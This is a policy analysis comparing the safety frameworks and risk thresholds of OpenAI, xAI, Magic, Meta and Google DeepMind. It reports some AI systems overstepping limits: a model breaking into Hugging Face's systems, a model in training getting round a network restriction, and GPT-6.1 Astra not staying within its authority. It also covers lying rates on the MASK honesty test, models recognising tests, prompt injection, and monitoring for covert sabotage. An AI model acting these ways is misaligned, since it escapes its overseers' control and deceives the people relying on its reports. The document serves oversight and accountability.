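OpenAI weakened its promise of outside checks in version 2. In 2023 it promised independent audits of its test results, though it would decide how often. In version 2 it promises outside testing of a model only if it thinks the release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible".

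### The clause about competitors

OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

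This clause has a sensible rationale. If attackers can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm and inconvenience legitimate users. But the last condition makes OpenAI's standard depend on another developer's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of serious attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50 per cent. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to argue that the overall risk had barely changed, which would be plausible if most attackers already preferred the rival's model. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if other companies adopted the same clause.

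The clause's best feature is the requirement to announce the change. This is a process promise, and outsiders who discovered that the safeguards had become weaker could tell whether OpenAI had kept it. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own assessment of the overall risk and of another company's protections, although OpenAI promises to share information supporting the comparison.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a table

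In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that version 2 of its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement didn't apply to this model. Both sides could find support in the framework's text.

OpenAI's table of capability thresholds lists the safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity. The model needs strong security, protection against misuse for external release, and protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project read these as requirements for every High model. On that reading, OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex as soon as it used the model widely inside the company.

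OpenAI's reading depended on the next column, which describes the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. There, the danger that a model could get around the company's own monitoring arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it saw no such danger.

The wording allows both readings because OpenAI didn't specify whether the description of the harm limits the list of safeguards. In another table, the row on long-range autonomy calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any area, which adds to the confusion. A critic can apply that to every High model, while OpenAI can apply it only to models with long-range autonomy because the row is about that capability. The framework also doesn't define "large-scale".

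The critics' reading seems more natural, because the misalignment safeguards appear in the list without a condition. Following it might also have taken OpenAI little effort. Under the framework, one acceptable argument for misalignment safeguards is that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could have made that argument in a Safeguards Report, supported it with test results, and asked the Safety Advisory Group to assess it. On OpenAI's reading, it didn't need to make this case in a Safeguards Report.

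The dispute is therefore largely about the burden of proof, which would have been difficult to meet. OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy among its "research categories", abilities that it was still studying and in some cases could not yet measure rigorously. When a requirement depends on such an ability, the developer has a lot of room to decide whether the requirement applies.

People disagreed about whether OpenAI had complied with this part of the framework, even though it is written in definite terms, with a threshold, a list of safeguards and the word "require".

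### The first Critical model

The strictest rule in version 2 applies to Critical models and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". No such standard existed in 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI had not yet made the update when it determined in August 2026 that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 18 August, after another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra and cyber-related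 research projects would remain paused until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI said it was also introducing safeguards earlier in development and monitoring models more closely throughout.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, described the safeguards such a model requires, and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force. OpenAI was still using the same levels two months later. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company gave a few vetted customers access to a model designed to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said this model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The company does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by the end of November.

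These pauses show that a threshold without a numerical risk limit can still affect what a company does. But the halt in version 2 ends once OpenAI has specified a standard, and OpenAI alone decides what that standard must achieve. The company also described its safeguards for Critical models when it already had a model that had to meet them, although a pass-fail limit must be set in advance.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

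In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes much of the subject that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

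The central rule again has the form of a pass-fail criterion. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It defines neither phrase. It says it leaves "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk, but it doesn't state the limit those margins would be measured from.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework specifies which harms count, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, where severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither framework sets a maximum probability for such harm.

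Britain's HSE suggests a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for a single event that kills 50 or more people, which is almost the same severity as OpenAI's figure. Suppose OpenAI's analysts estimated that a new model had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to an incident on that scale. That would be five times the British limit. Under OpenAI's framework, the model could pass or fail, and so could a model with a 1 in 10 chance, because the severity figure determines only whether OpenAI must consider the risk.

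OpenAI says it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and is still developing an approach for manipulation. This makes it harder for the company to use the usual defence of such gaps, that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster. If it has estimates, it could say which ones would be too high. The estimates may be rough, however, because OpenAI also says that it estimates risk "where appropriate and practicable" using tiers, which describe what a model can do but not how likely it is to cause harm.

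The Frontier Governance Framework sets three tiers for each of the main dangers. In cybersecurity and biology, the upper two closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but the tables omit what OpenAI must do when a model reaches them. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards for it, while the newer framework's entry for the top tier has only a description and some examples.

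OpenAI decides which tier a model belongs to through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not test scores alone. It sets score levels in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but neither framework publishes them. OpenAI has good reason to use judgment, since a test can be faulty or a model can do better in real use than in testing. It says it has sometimes used this discretion cautiously, treating a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It could also use this discretion to decide that a model with a worrying score was below the threshold.

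Set out by the four-part test, the main rules in the three documents look like this.

| Rule | Quantity | Limit | Judge | If the model falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework, deployment | Rating with safeguards in place | Medium | Leadership, subject to the board | No deployment |
| Version 2, High models | Remaining risk of severe harm | "Sufficiently" minimised, undefined | Leadership, subject to the board | No deployment |
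| Version 2, Critical models | Safeguards that OpenAI has specified | "Critical standard", undefined in 2025 | Leadership, subject to the board | Halt to development |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk | "Acceptable", undefined | Leadership, subject to the board | No deployment without more safeguards |

The new framework does make a useful process promise. For each model, OpenAI must document why it considers the risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". For example, it might write that its case depends on monitors catching 95 per cent of attempted cyberattacks. If the rate later fell to 80 per cent, staff could show that the justification had failed. OpenAI would still choose the condition after assessing the model, but it would at least commit to it before seeing new evidence.

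### Safety cases and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has since extended this kind of documentation to training. It published a post on safety cases for training in September 2026. On 18 November it followed this with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes precautions during research, internal use and public release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the safety cases must provide stronger evidence throughout training that a model's behaviour is aligned. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases.

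A duty to supply stronger evidence is a process promise until someone specifies how strong the evidence must be. A case might resemble the Safeguards Report in version 2, which covers the ways a model could cause harm, the protection against each, evidence that the protection works, and an assessment of the remaining risk. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group would assess that material and leadership would accept or reject it.

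Version 2 also gives examples of evidence that should count against a model, such as deceiving users or trying to escape from its container (the closed computing environment in which it runs). But OpenAI asks only that signs of deception and similar behaviour be "sufficiently minimal", so one bad result wouldn't necessarily be enough to reject the case.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it will reject a model. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The decision was costly, and it shows that someone at OpenAI was applying a standard.

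The public knew only part of that standard. In version 2, OpenAI says that a well-aligned model should "consistently" follow instructions that rule out harmful actions, so outsiders could have predicted that exceeding its authority would count against a model, but not how much would be too much. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 1 of every 200 tasks. A tester might call that consistent, but over 10 million tasks it would happen 50,000 times. Neither framework gives an acceptable rate, so readers can't tell whether a successor that exceeded its authority half as often would pass.

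OpenAI has sometimes been exact about safeguards. According to IT之家, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around a network restriction on 20 September. OpenAI also built a system that stops research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. An outsider with access could test that claim by timing how long the models take to stop. If the company refused to train any model that it couldn't stop within 35 seconds, the figure would become a pass-fail criterion for one safeguard, though passing would reveal little about the total risk.

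OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements cover on-site access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors may well find problems that OpenAI missed, but to conclude that a safety case had failed, and not just that it had weaknesses, they would need to know what it was required to show.

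### A limit on perplexity

In November OpenAI proposed a different kind of numerical limit, on how well AI models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should track this quantity and use it in shared safety standards.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The measure, log-perplexity, is calculated on text that the model hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p*₁ to the first correct token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* tokens, its log-perplexity is

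−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, where *n* = *N*.

A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI published scores for its models on a sample of its internal code, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared at each level. The middle column below converts the scores into the typical (geometric average) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

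| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Abilities OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | More advances expected, of unknown kinds |

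Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a suitable milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that he hopes for a standard that specifies a first limit and "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it".

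That is a good description of a pass-fail criterion, though the limit would be a capability threshold rather than a risk tolerance. The case for such a limit doesn't depend on estimating the probability of a disaster. Pachocki says that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A company that can't predict which abilities will come next has a reason to improve its monitoring before they appear.

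Perplexity also largely misses gains from later training and from letting a model reason for longer, because it reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and proposes using other measurements as well.

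Comparing scores across companies is difficult too, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total error of 200 units. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and scores 200 ÷ 250, or 0.8. The other divides it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0. Dividing by characters instead gives both 0.2, which removes this problem. It doesn't correct for one company having trained on text that resembles the test more closely. Competitors also can't test their models on OpenAI's private code.

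Ajeya Cotra of METR still called perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit. Mowshowitz thinks every leading developer should publish its scores, even if the lack of a common scale means readers can at first compare only models from the same company. Those comparisons would still show a sudden improvement at one company.

OpenAI adopted the idea as a company on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they propose that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and they consider perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for those thresholds. The criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on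 whether people can still monitor the models.

The proposal specifies a quantity for the first limit but no value, and the condition for passing it is again that safeguards are "sufficient". According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, the company concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". A developer waiting to train its next model would be a poor choice to judge whether monitoring had become good enough.

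OpenAI could set itself a first limit now, since it already measures its perplexity and has promised to keep publishing its progress. It wants shared standards instead because it fears a cautious developer would otherwise fall behind. According to The Vanguard USA, neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing to the idea.

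## xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind: limits on test scores and outcomes described in words

OpenAI has proposed numerical limits without giving them values. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published limits with values for two test scores as conditions for releasing its models. It released models that did not meet one of the limits, and it removed both in June 2026. Meta and Google DeepMind describe the disasters they want to prevent, but they do not say how likely a disaster must be for them to hold a model back.

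### xAI's two conditions for release

In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework that covered only future models not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In the final version, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment:

- the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry;
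- its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK must be below 1 in 2.

xAI built the biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and keeps it private. MASK is public, so outsiders can run it themselves. When xAI (2025) updated and renamed the framework in December, it kept both limits unchanged. It had said in August that it planned to add thresholds for other tests, and it repeated the plan in December without adding any.

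Each rule has a quantity, a limit and a method of measurement. xAI decides whether a model passes, but doesn't name the person or committee responsible. It only implies what happens if a model fails, by making the rules conditions for deployment, which should mean that a failing model isn't deployed. But in both versions xAI allows that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example is a model that could help hackers but would do more good than harm in the hands of trusted defenders. That exception is sensible, but xAI doesn't limit the clause to similar cases.

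### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

A model that makes a false statement may be lying or mistaken. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) distinguishes the two by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its stated beliefs. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a summary by the MASK team, describes a public set of more than 1,000 examples from situations where people expect honesty, such as professional communication and reporting statistics.

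Testers put the model in a situation that rewards lying. For instance, they might tell it to act as press officer for a company that has recalled a faulty product, then have a journalist ask whether there was a recall. They also ask the model about the recall in a separate conversation, without the pressure, to find out what it believes, and compare the answers. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a response counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs were consistent and the response explicitly contradicted them. The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions.

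The dishonesty rate is calculated over all questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief to contradict. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and lies on 430 of those 800. Its dishonesty rate is 43 per cent, which meets xAI's limit, but it lied on 54 per cent of the questions where it had a consistent belief. A model can also lower its rate by evading questions or by having beliefs too unstable to count.

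### Grok's scores

The scores of xAI's Grok models show that the limit could fail a model, and that failing it did not prevent a release.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Against the limit of 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (card of August 2025) | 43% | Passes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | 71.9% | Fails |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning (September 2025) | 47% | Passes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning (September 2025) | 63% | Fails |
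| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | 27%, on a modified test | Passes |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 0.67%, with new grading | Limit withdrawn |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 1.90%, with new grading | Limit withdrawn |

Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, had the worst result. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, xAI said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the company didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The essay points out that the limit applied to every deployment, whatever the use. xAI's reason is also weak because a coding agent often works for long stretches without anyone checking each step, so a false report that it has tested its changes could do more damage than a false answer in a chat.

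Grok 4 Fast came in two modes, and the one that skips reasoning to save time scored 63 per cent. xAI published that score in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) without discussing the limit, and judged the model to be low risk overall. It advised developers who particularly need truthful answers to turn reasoning on and instruct the model to be honest.

xAI found that adding a few lines telling the model to be truthful cut the rate from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning. Without reasoning, the rate fell from 63 to 54 per cent, which is still over the limit. The card is inconsistent about whether customers got a model with this instruction. According to one passage, xAI adopted it for Grok 4 Fast, but according to another, the deployed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) doesn't include it.

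xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a MASK score only for the single-agent version of the model. xAI did not test the multi-agent version, which was also available to users, because MASK requires system prompt changes that interfere with each agent's instructions. xAI therefore did not check one form of the product against a rule that was supposed to cover every deployment.

### Why one half?

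xAI has not explained the figure. Half has no special meaning on MASK, since a model that never lies scores zero and the test is not a guessing game in which 50 per cent would be chance.

MASK came out in early 2025, and the news site gentic.news gives early lie rates of 63 per cent for Grok 2, 53.5 for DeepSeek-V3, 48.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 44.5 for GPT-4o. If those figures are right, xAI's own older model, Grok 2, would have failed a limit of one half, as would DeepSeek-V3, while the two OpenAI models would have passed. The limit therefore seems based on what models of the time could achieve rather than on how much lying is dangerous.

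Grok 4 went on sale in July 2025 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI dated both the eventual report and the final framework 20 August. It may have settled on a limit of one half earlier, but when it published the final limit, its leading model was already on sale and had scored 43 per cent.

### What a pass on MASK reveals

xAI uses the MASK test as its deployment criterion for loss of control, reasoning that a model prone to deception would be harder to control. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published by AI Lab Watch, the test has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

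That seems slightly too strong, because most of the lies in MASK serve the person giving the instructions. A model that lies freely when a user wants it to is less trustworthy, and overseers depend partly on what models report about their own work. But the worrying case is a model that deceives its developer to protect its own aims, and such a model would have a strong reason to behave well in a test. xAI acknowledges in its framework that models may act differently when they recognise a test. During xAI's audits of Grok 4.20, the model mentioned that it might be in a test 9 per cent of the time, and xAI cautions that it could have noticed more often without saying so.

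The effect of the honesty instruction supports the same conclusion. A few lines of text cut Grok 4 Fast's lying by more than half without changing the trained model. This helps users, but it seems unlikely to reduce the chance of the model escaping human control by nearly as much.

Other measures can also get worse while the score improves. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, dishonesty fell from 43 to 27 per cent, but the share of harmful multi-step tasks that the model carried out rose from 14 to 30 per cent. The success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, rose from 2 to 33 per cent. Differences in how xAI ran the tests may explain some of these changes. xAI had no limit on either of the measures that got worse, so neither result could count as a failure.

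### The limit nobody outside could check

The biology and chemistry limit is closer to the harm it is meant to prevent, because an attacker might ask these questions, but xAI didn't report the result. The cards for Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.20 give near-zero answer rates on a broad set of plainly criminal requests, which is a different and probably easier test. For Grok 4.20, xAI reports that its filter for restricted chemical and biological knowledge blocks "almost all direct requests", but gives no figure.

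A test of only 60 restricted questions would have been enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the answer rate was below 1 in 20, provided the model refused them all. This follows from the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure.

Later cards give more detail, and the results depend heavily on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that the model refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology questions and 96.7 per cent of dangerous chemistry questions. The 2.1 and 3.3 per cent it answered would be well within the old limit if the questions were comparable. Grok 4.6 refused all of them. Another internal test used biology questions that are not malicious in themselves but whose answers could help someone build a weapon. Grok 4.5 refused only 83.3 per cent of the most serious group, and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7 per cent. xAI normally ran tests in that part of the card without its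 production filters, so customers may get fewer answers. Still, a company that can choose which questions count as restricted has a lot of influence over whether it passes.

Even an honest pass would leave the danger unclear. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten particular questions, and a model answers each attempt at a restricted question with a probability of exactly 5 per cent, independently of the others. With one attempt per question, the chance of getting all ten is

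0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

If a model answers 1 in 20 attempts and an attacker can try 60 phrasings of each of ten questions, the chance of getting an answer to any one question is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, and the chance of getting all ten is about 62 per cent. This assumes the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, since a filter that blocks a topic tends to block it however someone asks, and xAI could also ban a persistent user. But the same score of 1 in 20 is compatible with giving an attacker almost no help or a great deal. To connect the score to harm, xAI would need to estimate how many people try, how often they can retry, and how far the answers get them.

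### xAI drops both numbers

xAI (2026) replaced its framework on 30 June 2026 with a version that has neither limit. The company will now go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, after considering the scale and probability of harm and adding a safety margin. It doesn't define "acceptable". It does promise to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, which it would need to do before it could set a real risk tolerance.

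The new text is firmer than the old in some respects. Its rule about acceptable risk covers development as well as release, and it omits the clause that let benefits outweigh a test result. A company could apply this rule more strictly than a limit of one half on MASK, but it could also use it to justify any level of risk, and outsiders would have no figure to compare with its decision.

xAI launched its next major model, Grok 4.5, only eight days after the change, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the model's card, the company calls its MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It also changed the grading, so that a response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a fair argument for this, since an actor speaking a part isn't lying. But in many honesty tests the role is what creates the pressure, and a lenient grader could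 excuse most of the behaviour the test exists to detect. The rate fell from 27 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 0.67 per cent, about a fortieth. Without a score for Grok 4.5 on the earlier test, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the marking.

The rate for Grok 4.6 was nearly three times as high, at 1.90 per cent, a figure that xAI corrected five days after first publishing the card. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) cites the June framework as the one that applies and reports that the model's dual-use knowledge is below that framework's "safety thresholds", but the framework doesn't state any. The model scored 67.4 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and xAI's card for Grok 4 put human experts at 22.1 per cent on the text-only version. xAI may have good reasons for setting the threshold above the model's score, such as the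 hands-on skill that a written test can't measure, but no one can judge that unless xAI publishes the threshold.

### Magic and the test that models outgrew

In July 2024, Magic, a small company that develops coding models, said it would add a full set of tests for dangerous abilities to its policy once its models scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming-contest problems. It would do this before substantial further development or public release. The 50 per cent score triggers this work but does not set a limit on risk.

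Magic's threshold did not stay informative for long. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 65.9 per cent for its R1 model. A trigger is supposed to go off early, so it has not failed just because models exceed it. But once every leading model does, the threshold no longer separates models that need special care from those that don't, and a developer needs a second threshold, which Magic had not written.

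### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes rather than tests. It lists outcomes in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. One is an automated break-in to the network of a large, well-defended company. Another is the spread of known weapons of medium impact to people with little or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios, or ways someone might bring it about, and then asked what a model would contribute.

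Meta's framework put models at one of three risk levels. A model was a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate that risk in the planned release, in which case Meta would stop development. A model was a high risk if it gave significant help towards a scenario without enabling it. Meta would not release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, which meant that the model gave no significant help.

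Meta's approach is more direct than xAI's. It specifies which events Meta is trying to prevent and has a definite rule for stopping, which is why SaferAI scored Meta highest of the twelve companies on halting development. The difficulty is in the words that sort models into levels.

The word "uniquely" makes Meta's rule depend on what else is available. Suppose a group of amateurs has a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon unaided and a 10 per cent chance with Meta's model. If a rival has already released a model that gives them a 9 per cent chance, Meta's model adds only one percentage point. Meta could reasonably conclude that its model doesn't uniquely enable anything, and the rival could use the same argument about Meta's model. This is the same problem with marginal risk, and under this rule it determines whether a company stops development.

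"Significant" is no easier to apply. In a hypothetical trial, 4 of 40 untrained teams (10 per cent) complete a key laboratory task without the model, and 10 of 40 (25 per cent) complete it with the model. One reviewer might call that a large increase, classify the risk as high and block the release. Another, looking at the same data, might correctly reply that the result falls short of the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance, classify the risk as moderate and allow the release. Meta could have prevented this disagreement by stating beforehand how big an increase would be too big, and how certain it had to be.

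Meta revised the framework in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, the first model in the series that replaced Llama. Meta said the new version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, covers more kinds of risk, including loss of control, and strengthens its decisions about deployment. It also promised reports on the safety testing of its most advanced models, which should make its reasoning easier to follow. However, Meta does not appear to have stated a maximum probability for any of the outcomes.

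### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2025, sets capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. For example, a model reaches the level for weapons if it helps attackers with low or moderate resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The framework also includes a formal review.

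Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it adds one expected death per year. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the increase that would reach the level, so it is unclear whether this one does. A model that adds a 1 in 10 yearly chance of an attack that kills ten people also adds one expected death per year, though many people would regard the rarer, larger attack as worse.

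Once a model reaches a level for misuse, the company writes a safety case and releases the model only if its governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Version 3.0 extended this kind of review to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research. This closes a gap, because such a model could be dangerous before any customer has access to it. There is still no stated limit on acceptable risk for either external release or internal use.

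Google DeepMind is more definite about theft. For each capability level, it names a security level on RAND's scale, which runs from 1 to 5 according to which attackers a company's protections can stop. A model at the weapons level calls for security level 2, enough to stop most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. A model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers calls for security level 4, which is meant to withstand the routine operations of the most capable states. A security team can test parts of this by attacking the system, which can fail the test. Google DeepMind weakens the requirement by presenting some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that protecting one company's model does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere.

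Google DeepMind sets no criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment and describes its approach as exploratory. It watches for models that reason well enough about their own situation to undermine human control covertly. As a first protection, it suggests automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning, though it expects to need other methods for models whose reasoning people can't monitor.

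xAI and Google DeepMind thus made opposite choices about the same danger. xAI set a number on a test that barely touches the problem. Google DeepMind declined to set one, which at least avoids giving false assurance, but leaves the decision about a possibly misaligned model with no condition that it could fail. An interim rule was possible without solving the whole problem. The company could have promised, for instance, not to use a model widely if monitors missed more than a stated share of the sabotage attempts that testers had planted.

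The rules compare as follows on the four-part test.

| Rule | Quantity | Limit | Judge | If the model falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 to June 2026 | Dishonesty on MASK | Below 1 in 2 | xAI | No deployment implied, but xAI released models that failed |
| xAI, since June 2026 | Probability and severity of harm | "Acceptable", undefined | xAI | No development or release |
| Magic, 2024 | Score on LiveCodeBench | 50%, as a trigger | Magic | More tests before going further |
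| Meta, 2025 | Whether the model "uniquely" enables a disaster | "Uniquely", left to judgement | Meta | Halt to development |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Added likelihood of severe harm | "Acceptable", undefined | Internal governance body | No release |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment | None | None | None | None stated |

### The problem with proxies

A proxy is something a developer can measure in place of the thing it cares about. Every safety test is a proxy, because nobody can measure a catastrophe before releasing the model that might cause it. A proxy is useful as long as it tracks the risk. That link tends to weaken once a company needs a good score, because it is usually easier to raise the score, for example by adding a line to the prompt or using a more lenient grader, than to reduce the danger. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary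 policy.

A limit described as an outcome, such as a biological attack, can't be confused with a test score. But if Meta releases a model and no disaster follows, it still can't show that it judged the risk correctly. A model with a 1 in 20 chance each year of enabling a disaster would probably not enable one in any given year. Waiting to see whether a disaster happens is therefore a very poor way to check whether a company kept its promise, and in the meantime outsiders have only the company's opinion that the risk was moderate or acceptable.

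SaferAI's scheme would combine the two approaches by deriving the limits on test scores from a stated risk tolerance. None of these companies has published that calculation. It is hard because, as in the ten-question example, the resulting probability can range from negligible to more than half depending on how often an attacker can retry.

In the meantime, xAI's crude numbers have some value because outsiders can check them. Critics could show that Grok Code Fast 1 had missed the limit by comparing two figures, without access to xAI's staff or internal documents. Anyone could also see that the limit had disappeared by the time Grok 4.5 arrived, and ask why. When a company relaxes its private idea of "acceptable" from one model to the next, outsiders have no published figure that would reveal the change. xAI still released the failing models and faced no visible consequences. But the criticism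 was specific enough that xAI could have answered it by defending its exception, fixing the model or admitting that one half was the wrong number.

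## The EU Code of Practice and American state laws

xAI wrote its own two test limits, so it could also delete them. Laws in the European Union and three American states now attach duties to what developers write in their safety frameworks, but none of these laws puts a figure on acceptable risk. Under the European rules, a developer must set measurable thresholds, justify them, and hold a model back if it finds the risk unacceptable. The American laws mostly require developers to publish a framework and follow it, and leave the contents to them. New York did pass a bar on releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk", but rewrote the law three months after the governor signed it.

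### The European code and its signatories

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of control or help with weapons. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes in detail how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

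In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed any of the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Seven of the twelve developers that SaferAI assessed have therefore signed the safety chapter.

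### From risk tiers to a decision

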